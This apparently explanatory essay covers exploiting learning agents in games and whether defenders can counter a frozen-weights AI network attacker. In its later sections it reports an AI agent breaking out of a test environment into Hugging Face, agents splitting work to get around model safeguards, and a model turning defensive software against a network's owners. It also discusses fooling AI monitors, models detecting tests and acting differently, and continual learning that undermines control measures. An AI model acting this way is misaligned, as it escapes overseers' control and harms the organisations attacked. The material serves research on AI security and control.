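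Real learners often work from inaccurate information and adjust less as they gain experience. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis study whether this protects them from exploitation. In their example, a goalkeeper leans towards the side that would have been best to cover in the past, and the kicker knows this. Errors in the goalkeeper's scouting report make the lean less predictable. But under fairly general conditions, a kicker who alternates in the right way can still make a total gain that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ kicks. The gain per kick therefore shrinks towards zero, as the regret guarantee requires.

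### Manipulation when interests are not opposed

In a zero-sum game, a limit on the learner's losses also limits the opponent's gains. This isn't true in other games, as *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows with a small example. The table shows a version of that example with one payoff set to 0.1. The payoff of the "optimiser", who knows how the learner behaves, comes first in each cell.

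| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the optimiser had to announce one mixed strategy and the learner chose a best response to it, the optimiser could not average more than zero. Economists call this benchmark the *Stackelberg value*. But suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action with the highest total so far. The optimiser can then play top for 500 rounds and bottom for the other 500:

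1. While the optimiser plays top, the learner settles on left, which earns it 0.1 a round. The total for left reaches 50. The optimiser earns nothing.
2. The optimiser switches to bottom, and left now costs the learner 1 point a round. The learner keeps playing it for about 50 rounds because its total is still the highest.
3. The total for left falls below zero, so the learner moves to right, whose total has been zero all along. Middle would now earn it 1 point a round, but the total for middle stands at about −450 and only catches up at the end of the match. The optimiser earns 2 points a round for the last 450 rounds.

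The optimiser finishes with about 900 points. The learner finishes with about zero, and it has almost no regret because playing any single action in every round would not have given it more. However, it would have earned 450 points if it had played middle each time it played right.

Deng and colleagues prove that this plan works against any learner, including Hedge, that rarely chooses actions whose total score so far is well below the best action's. Hedge switches more gradually, so the optimiser earns less against it in a short match. But in long matches, the optimiser's average can get arbitrarily close to 1 point a round if the 0.1 is replaced by a small enough number.

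An opponent can also profit by keeping the learner on a single action. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (2021) uses linear programming to find the best mixed strategy for doing this against a player using fictitious play. In the example above, that approach would earn at most the Stackelberg value, and the optimiser earns more by moving the learner from one action to another.

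A stricter kind of learner, called a *no-swap-regret* learner, can prevent this. In the long run, it could not have done noticeably better by following a rule such as "play middle whenever you played right". Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser cannot average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner. If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection.

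### Exploiting mistakes safely

A player that departs from equilibrium to punish a mistake takes a risk, because the opponent may have made the mistake on purpose. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that a player could not exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but later disproved this. Their method in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) is to risk only what the opponent has already given away.

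They call an opponent's strategy a *gift* if it does worse than a best response against one of the player's equilibrium strategies. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, since every move breaks even against the uniform mix. But suppose there were a fourth move, "pass", that always gave the other player a point. If the opponent passed once while the player was using the uniform mix, the player would have an allowance of 1 point. It could use this for one round of constant paper, which has an exploitability of 1, or for four rounds of a mix with an exploitability of 0.25. Even if the opponent had passed as a trap and then played a best response, the player's expected total would not fall below zero.

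The player needs a model of the opponent to choose a profitable counter-strategy, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right. One of the algorithms calculates the best response to its current model and how exploitable that response would be. It plays the response if the allowance is large enough to cover that exploitability, and an equilibrium strategy if not. In poker, the algorithm adds to the allowance cautiously. It assumes the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that did not come up, so that it doesn't count winnings from luck as the opponent's mistakes.

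In large games, the player may have only an approximate equilibrium to start from. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the player's original strategy. The player can then try to exploit opponents without lowering its original guarantee, even if that guarantee was imperfect.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead lets the program risk losing up to a fixed amount per hand. The program counts the opponent's actions, and once it has strong evidence of a bias, it computes a counter-strategy that assumes the opponent follows the observed pattern only some of the time. Before using the counter-strategy, the program calculates the exact best response to it, and rejects the counter-strategy if the possible loss is over the limit.

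In Leduc poker, this method gained 6.2 times as much from 24 test opponents as a method that waited for enough evidence to exploit them fully, and it stayed within its limit. Another program used the same estimates but mixed a best response into its equilibrium strategy. Its exploitability was 2.04, compared with 0.15 for the program that checked its strategies first.

These checks require an exact best response, so they work only in sufficiently small games. McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, had already proposed limiting how much a player risks on its model of the opponent, but Jeary and Turrini note that the guarantee held only for an infinitely long match. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, says that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

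### Adapting without new weights

A player can also learn about its opponent without changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three places where an AI system can store what it has learned (*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*).

| Where the system stores it | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context window (the text a language model can see at once) | Until the session ends | Earlier turns of a conversation |
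| External store | Across sessions | Memory features and files of notes |
| Weights or other parameters | Across sessions | Training that continues after release |

Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it has none of these. By that definition, a chatbot with fixed weights and a memory is not frozen. Developers often use the word for the weights alone, so a model they call frozen may still change its behaviour.

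A trained network can adapt during a game, as ROA-Star does in StarCraft II when it predicts what its opponent is building. Huang and colleagues compared versions of their AlphaStar copy with and without prediction and scouting after five days of training. With them, the win rate rose from 22% to 52% against one opponent with a set plan, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three others. The improved version also varied its early buildings more between opponents. ROA-Star adapted only to what it saw in the current game, while the professionals who played it could learn from one game to the next.

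Even an ordinary program can adapt in this way if it keeps a record. One of the rock-paper-scissors programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for Hennes and colleagues contains 32 methods for predicting the opponent's next throw. It weights each method by the fifth power of its recent score, so a method that scores twice as high as another has 32 times the influence. It also considers how the opponent might be predicting the program's throws. The program won an average of 238.3 points a match against the benchmark's 43 programs, although its code never changed.

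The same approach had mixed results in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. Against an opponent that always called, the programs from the most elaborate version of the method won an average of 110.3 chips, compared with 62.1 for an equilibrium strategy. They had learned to stop bluffing and to raise with strong cards. Against an opponent that folded whenever possible, they won 42.0, compared with 57.4 for the equilibrium strategy. Their adaptability also had a drawback, since they lost an average of 4.4 chips to the equilibrium strategy itself.

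### Language models in a repeated game

Hennes and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3 language models directly in rock-paper-scissors. The models had no special training for the game, and their weights stayed fixed. Before each of the 1,000 throws in a match, the model received the earlier throws as text and predicted the opponent's next throw. The player chose the move that would beat it.

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, won an average of 193.2 points a match against the 43 programs. It beat 25 of them and lost to 18, by at most 67.2 points. These are some of its average results:

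| Opponent | Average result over 1,000 throws |
|---|---|
| Always plays rock | +995.0 |
| Plays what would have beaten the last move | +969.8 |
| Uniform random play | −9.3 |
| Follows the digits of pi | −28.5 |
| Greenberg | −29.3 |
| PhasenBott | −52.8 |

The model could not have won 995 points from one opponent and 970 from the other by playing the same sequence, so it must have been adapting during the match. But it learned nothing useful about the program that follows the digits of pi, even though a player that recognised the digits would win every throw. PhasenBott and Greenberg, which are much better at predicting opponents, both beat the model.

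The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, won an average of 167 points, so a small network is enough for much of this ability. In an earlier test by Lanctot and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla averaged 201.0 points, with a worst loss of 45.8. A different kind of player, which learned by minimising regret in self-play, averaged 164.8 points, with a worst loss of 16.3. It won somewhat less than the larger language models but was harder for these opponents to beat.

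These results do not establish how exploitable the language models are, because none of the 43 programs could run a copy of the model it was playing. An attacker with a copy could run it on the same record of throws and try to predict its next move, as the opponent does with the fictitious player in matching pennies. Such an attacker might win far more than 67.2 points.

### Memory and shared notes

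A language model loses what it has learned about an opponent when the session ends, unless that information is saved in an external store. For example, a coding agent (a language model that can use tools to work on software) can record its mistakes and successful methods in a file and read the file before its next task. Its weights are the same, but it may act differently because it starts with different information.

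Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a store of notes can be separate for each user or shared. If many copies of a model share one, one copy's experience can change what all the others do. An opponent who could otherwise exploit the same weakness in each copy in turn might then be able to do so only until one copy recorded it. That copy would have to recognise what went wrong and write a useful note, and the copies would have to find and apply the note later.

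Memory also gives an opponent something new to exploit. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that someone could gradually steer a system with a series of requests that each seem harmless. This resembles the optimiser's plan in Deng and colleagues' example, where the learner's experience led it to choose badly later. If copies of a model share notes, one misleading entry could affect many of them. Adding more information can also make a model less accurate, because current language models sometimes perform worse with very long contexts.

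### Does open-ended learning require new weights?

Researchers disagree about how far a model can get with context and notes alone. Some argue that these are not enough for *open-ended* learning, in which a system keeps developing new ideas and building on them without human help. Their test case is inventing a new field, then others that depend on it. Language models have difficulty with large bodies of interconnected ideas that were absent from their training, and a model that relied only on its context would eventually need to hold a library of such ideas there and reason about all of them together. These researchers conclude that the new knowledge has to go into the weights, and some of them doubt that even this would make language models capable of open-ended learning.

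Others see learning after release as a matter of degree. They point out that agents already keep notes, reusable instructions and tools, and argue that major advances may not need a breakthrough in updating weights. Some of them still see a strong case that certain kinds of learning need weight updates. The two sides disagree mainly about how much useful learning can happen before weight updates become necessary, and how soon a growing collection of notes becomes too complicated for the model to use.

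The game results partly support both sides. A language model can detect that an opponent always plays rock within a few dozen throws, and it can respond without any change to its weights. But an opponent's habits in rock-paper-scissors are much simpler than a new field of science, so success in the game is weak evidence about open-ended learning.

Weight updates can also fail to teach a player a general defence. KataGo did not learn one against the cyclic attack in a year of updates, though a person can learn it from a short explanation. Giving a language model that explanation in a note might help it more than training on many examples, provided it could recognise the danger on the board and work out the right move.

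## What follows for an AI attacker that does not learn?

KataGo stayed the same while an opponent trained to beat it. An AI system with frozen weights that attacks computer networks would be in KataGo's position, and the networks' defenders would be in the opponent's. This reverses the roles in the Go experiments, where the attacker was the one that learned. If the comparison holds, defenders should eventually find a response that works and be able to keep using it, even against an AI far more capable than they are.

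This is an inference from games, which the Go and poker experiments did not test. It needs six premises:

1. The attacker's behaviour is fixed.
2. The attacker departs from equilibrium, so a reply exists that exploits it.
3. Defenders see enough of its behaviour to find a weakness.
4. They find a reply in time.
5. They can use the reply before the attacker has done decisive damage.
6. The attacker has no other way to change.

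Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, makes a similar argument about StarCraft II. A best-of-five match in one sitting favours a program like AlphaStar, but a hundred games over a month would favour a professional, who can learn how the program plays. The results of the two professionals who drew level with ROA-Star within 20 games support this. Bouchard also reports that some top players guessed AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few Grandmasters kept meeting it and learned to beat it. This guess is less convincing because AlphaStar played anonymously.

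### One model, many attacks

A frozen model computes a fixed rule, but different instructions can lead it to attack in different ways. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to imitate five known hacking groups. The model attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a business and one on a military organisation, while another AI agent defended them.

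The early stages of the attacks looked similar whichever group the model was imitating. In eight of the ten runs on the business network, the model used the same piece of defensive software against its owners, although none of the group descriptions suggested this. A defender who had seen this once could prepare for it. But 55–80% of the techniques in those ten runs matched the published profile of the imitated group, so the instructions probably made some difference. Defenders therefore need responses that work against everything the model might do under different instructions, and one attack may reveal only a small part of that.

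### Is there a weakness worth exploiting?

Dedicated opponents have found serious weaknesses in many strong game programs. KataGo's creator, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". An attacker with limited training is also unlikely to be at equilibrium.

However, exploitability measures how far a strategy's worst-case result falls short of the value of the game, and that value may favour the attacker. Suppose the best possible attacker would succeed in 60% of its campaigns against the best possible defence. An AI attacker that succeeds in only 40% against the best reply to it is exploitable, but defenders who find that reply still lose that 40%.

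The network can matter more than the skill of either side. In Balassone and colleagues' experiment, all ten attacks on the business network succeeded, and all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which of two models defended. A security team might therefore gain more from redesigning its network than from studying the attacker's habits.

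### What defenders can see

The adversary played about a million games against KataGo and saw every move. Network defenders see only what their monitoring records and may not know an attack has begun.

In rock-paper-scissors, 36 rounds gave fair evidence that a player was choosing rock half the time. An observer who saw only a random quarter of the rounds would need about 144 rounds of play. An attacker can make its strategy harder to identify by hiding its most revealing actions. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models an intrusion as a game in which the defender is unsure whether an attack is under way. Once the defender is certain that it is, the attacker can avoid detection only by giving up, so it does better when the defender is uncertain. An attacker could learn stealth in training and keep it after its weights are frozen.

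On the other hand, a long campaign leaves a lot of evidence. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*, a commentary on a 2026 incident, describes how an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent took more than 17,000 actions, including thousands that failed, and Hugging Face used another AI to reconstruct what had happened. Kellin Pelrine learned the attack on KataGo from game records, so defenders may not need to face an attacker many times themselves if others share their records.

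### Finding a reply in time

People have had mixed success at learning to beat game-playing programs. Some professionals caught up with ROA-Star, but very few teams beat OpenAI Five. The professionals who played Libratus lost, although it was also repairing weaknesses in its strategy. People learned to beat KataGo consistently only after a program had found a strategy they could copy. Human defenders may therefore need their own AI systems to find a strategy that beats a fixed AI attacker.

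A known attack that does not change can be easy to counter, as KataGo's first round of defence showed. But KataGo could practise against the exact adversary as often as necessary, which a company under attack usually cannot do.

### When one success is enough

Even a perfect response is useless if it comes after the attacker has succeeded. Suppose the attacker needs to succeed only once, each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, and defenders block the attack completely after $n$ attempts. The probability that the attacker succeeds before the block is $1-0.9^n$.

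| Attempts before defenders block the attack | Chance that the attacker has already succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 20 | 88% |

A partial response helps defenders less. If they cut the attacker's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 5% after the fifth attempt, and the attacker then makes another 15, its chance of succeeding at least once is 73%.

AI attackers can also make many attempts cheaply. If each of 17,000 attempts had an independent chance of only 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one success would be 82%. (The 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face incident were steps in a campaign, not independent attempts, so this only illustrates the effect of scale.)

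The assumption of independence matters a great deal for an attacker that doesn't learn. Suppose one network in ten has a particular flaw, and the attacker's method always works on those networks and never on others. Repeating the method on the same network doesn't change the result, so twenty attempts there have a 10% chance of success, while twenty attempts against different networks have an 88% chance of at least one success. Balassone and colleagues' attackers succeeded in half their runs overall, but on the military network they ran out of promising routes and kept repeating the same scans. Such an attacker may pose little danger to most defenders and still be almost certain to succeed against at least one.

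The first victim's experience could then protect everyone else, if the victim shares it and the others act on it. That would still be too late if the first successful attack is a disaster.

### When every stage must succeed

Many attacks require a series of successes, such as getting into a network, gaining more access and reaching the valuable data. If there are ten stages with a 90% chance each, the whole attack succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If defenders recognise the attack after the third stage and cut the chance at each later stage to 50%, the probability falls to

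$$0.9^3 \times 0.5^7 \approx 0.6\%.$$

Here, a mediocre response from the defenders at every remaining stage makes the attack about 60 times less likely to succeed. They don't need to find one decisive weakness, but they do have to respond while the attack is going on.

The calculation also assumes that one failure ends the campaign. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models how releasing an AI system affects attackers and defenders, assumes that a player who fails stays at the same stage and can try again. Under that rule, cutting the chance of success at the later stages to 50% raises the average number of attempts needed to complete all ten stages from about 11 to about 17. The attacker still finishes eventually unless defenders use the extra time to remove the flaw or block the attacker's access.

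Starting again from the beginning has a similar effect. If each campaign has a 0.6% chance of success, 100 independent campaigns have about a 44% chance of at least one success. Defenders are therefore much safer against a multistage attack if they can make each failure set the attacker back, for example by removing its access.

Defenders may have little time to adapt. On Balassone and colleagues' business network, the outcome was clear within two or three hours. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that slow, compliance-focused security practices give attackers with AI a window of opportunity, though it expects large organisations to benefit most from automated defence in the long run. The AI attacker's weights may stay fixed for months, but defenders gain little from this if they take just as long to approve a change.

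### Other ways for the attacker to change

The final premise is probably the weakest for current AI agents. A model with frozen weights can adapt in context and keep notes between sessions. HunterJay argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If so, an attacker's frozen weights would give defenders little protection.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, thinks language models cannot do open-ended learning. Even if he is right, an attacker might only need to notice that one method has stopped working and try another it already knows.

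The evidence on this is also mixed. Balassone and colleagues' attackers got stuck in repetitive loops on the military network, while the agent that broke into Hugging Face failed thousands of times and kept following whatever still looked promising. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this incident involved many agents working together. Agents that communicate can share what they find, so a group may adapt even if each agent's weights stay the same.

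The people using a fixed model can also adapt. Anderson also describes a hacking group that divided its campaign among several agents to get around the model's safeguards. If defenders block such a group, its members can change the model's instructions or tools without altering its weights.

Defenders can train against an attacker that adapts to their defence instead of assuming a fixed one. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* does this with a form of fictitious play and finds that it improves the defence. As in poker, such a defence may gain less against a predictable opponent, but it is less likely to fail when the opponent changes.

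### Who has a copy of the model?

Network defenders might be able to rehearse against an AI attacker, as the Go researchers did against KataGo, but that depends on who has the model.

| Who has the model | What defenders can do |
|---|---|
| A developer that cooperates with defenders | Rehearse attacks repeatedly and test replies before using them |
| Anyone, because the weights are public | Rehearse against the public version, though the attacker may have modified its own |
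| Only the attacker | Study records of past attacks and use similar models as substitutes |

A developer whose model is stolen or acts without permission normally still has a copy, so the developer can search that copy for weaknesses even while the model is attacking someone else. This could be a large advantage, because an attacker cannot copy a human security team and replay an encounter until it wins.

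The defenders' software may be easier to copy. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that an AI system used to train or check another will probably have exploitable weaknesses. If defenders rely on a frozen AI monitor, it is a fixed target, as KataGo was, and the attacker may be able to find inputs that fool it. An attacker with frozen weights could still fool the monitor by trial and error, or with an attack that someone else had prepared.

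The weights alone do not always determine how an attacker behaves, so defenders may also need its instructions, tools and accumulated notes to rehearse accurately.

KataGo also played the same way in the researchers' training games as it did elsewhere. A language model might detect a rehearsal and behave differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) raises the possibility that models that learn during use might come to detect tests and act more cautiously in them. A model could also learn to distinguish tests from real use before its weights are frozen. Defenders would then be preparing for behaviour that they won't see in a real attack.

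### Retraining between campaigns

An attacker can be fixed during each campaign and still change between campaigns. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers currently train a language model, freeze it, test it and release it, then start again with the next version. Updating models this way resembles Libratus's overnight repairs.

Defenders can rely on what they have learned about the weights until the next update. After that, they have to check whether their replies still work. The Go results suggest that the retrained side can have an advantage, because repairs took less computation than the search for new attacks. But defenders may not have to start from nothing, because a retrained AI attacker might keep an old weakness in a slightly different form. Even after KataGo had trained on the cyclic attack, an older adversary could learn a new variant of it.

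Whether an update helps attackers or defenders depends largely on who controls it. If criminals use a company's model through an online service, the company can retrain it to refuse requests to help with attacks, so the next version may help defenders. A hostile organisation with its own model could improve it using records of failed attacks.

An AI acting alone would have to obtain computing power and train itself successfully. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes argues that a language model trained on its own conclusions would eventually lock in its mistakes and then build on them. This problem might be less severe for attacks on computer systems, where the AI can often check whether a method worked. The AI would still have to avoid losing other abilities while training.

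### Where the comparison with games fails

Go has fixed rules, so KataGo's opponent could not take away its turns or shut down its computer. Network defenders can disconnect machines, cancel passwords and sometimes switch off the model itself, so they may be able to stop an attacker without finding any weakness in its strategy. The attacker also has more options than a Go player, and might go after a supplier the defenders had not thought to protect or persuade an employee to help. Nobody can list every possible action, so there is no practical way to compute a best response or the attacker's exploitability.

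An attack also usually has more than two sides. It may involve several AI agents, the people directing them, software companies, customers and governments, and their interests are only partly opposed. The minimax theorem does not cover this case. Anderson adds that safety properties of individual agents often do not carry over to a group, so a defence that works against one copy of a model might not work against many cooperating copies.

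Defenders may also fail to act together. KataGo's adversary was a single program trained for one goal, whereas companies may hide attacks from one another and governments may disagree about who is responsible. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* argues that a hostile AI would make slow, secret moves that raised no general alarm, and that people would be unlikely to unite against it. But it also argues that people can make many preparations now, before such an AI can respond. Both claims are speculative, and the game experiments don't test either.

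### Who gets the last move?

Subramani, Arike and colleagues make a related argument about the safety measures that developers apply to their own models in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts from 2026. They say these measures have so far had a "last-mover advantage", because a developer can finish training a model, look for dangerous behaviour and add safeguards, knowing that the weights will not change in response. They believe continual learning, in which a model keeps learning during use, would remove this advantage.

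*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the series, describes three likely consequences:

- **Tests before release would become less informative.** A model may behave differently after months of accumulated experience, and testers would have difficulty creating realistic experience of that kind in advance.
- **Removing dangerous information from the training data would offer less protection.** The model could learn the missing information later.
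- **Some methods of controlling untrusted models could become less effective.** If a model sees how a monitor scores its actions and learns from those scores, it is in effect training to get past the monitor.

The series credits Samuel Knoche with raising the same concern earlier. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche points out that many alignment techniques assume frozen weights, and argues that safety guarantees could drift once a model learns during use. Stephanie Chan similarly writes in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that does not change.

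None of these papers claims that human defenders would therefore beat an AI attacker with frozen weights. That is a further inference, and having the last move is not always enough. In a two-player zero-sum game, going second gives no advantage against an equilibrium strategy, and against a weaker strategy the second player still has to find the right reply.

The advantage is also less complete than the phrase "last move" suggests. Subramani and colleagues regard the note files that coding agents already use as an early form of continual learning, though they consider current models very weak at it. A commenter on Knoche's post wrote that nobody knows how much continual learning would be enough to break the usual assumptions.

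Continual learning could also help developers. They might correct a model soon after it misbehaves, and they could read its memories for signs of trouble if those are in plain language. They might also stop the model from learning from any output that a monitor rejects.

Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model that can change without limit in ways nobody can read, although competition could push them to do so. They suggest companies might instead keep such models mostly internal and often release fixed copies, as quickly as they can test them. Safety testers would get the last move again with each release, but they would have less time to use it.
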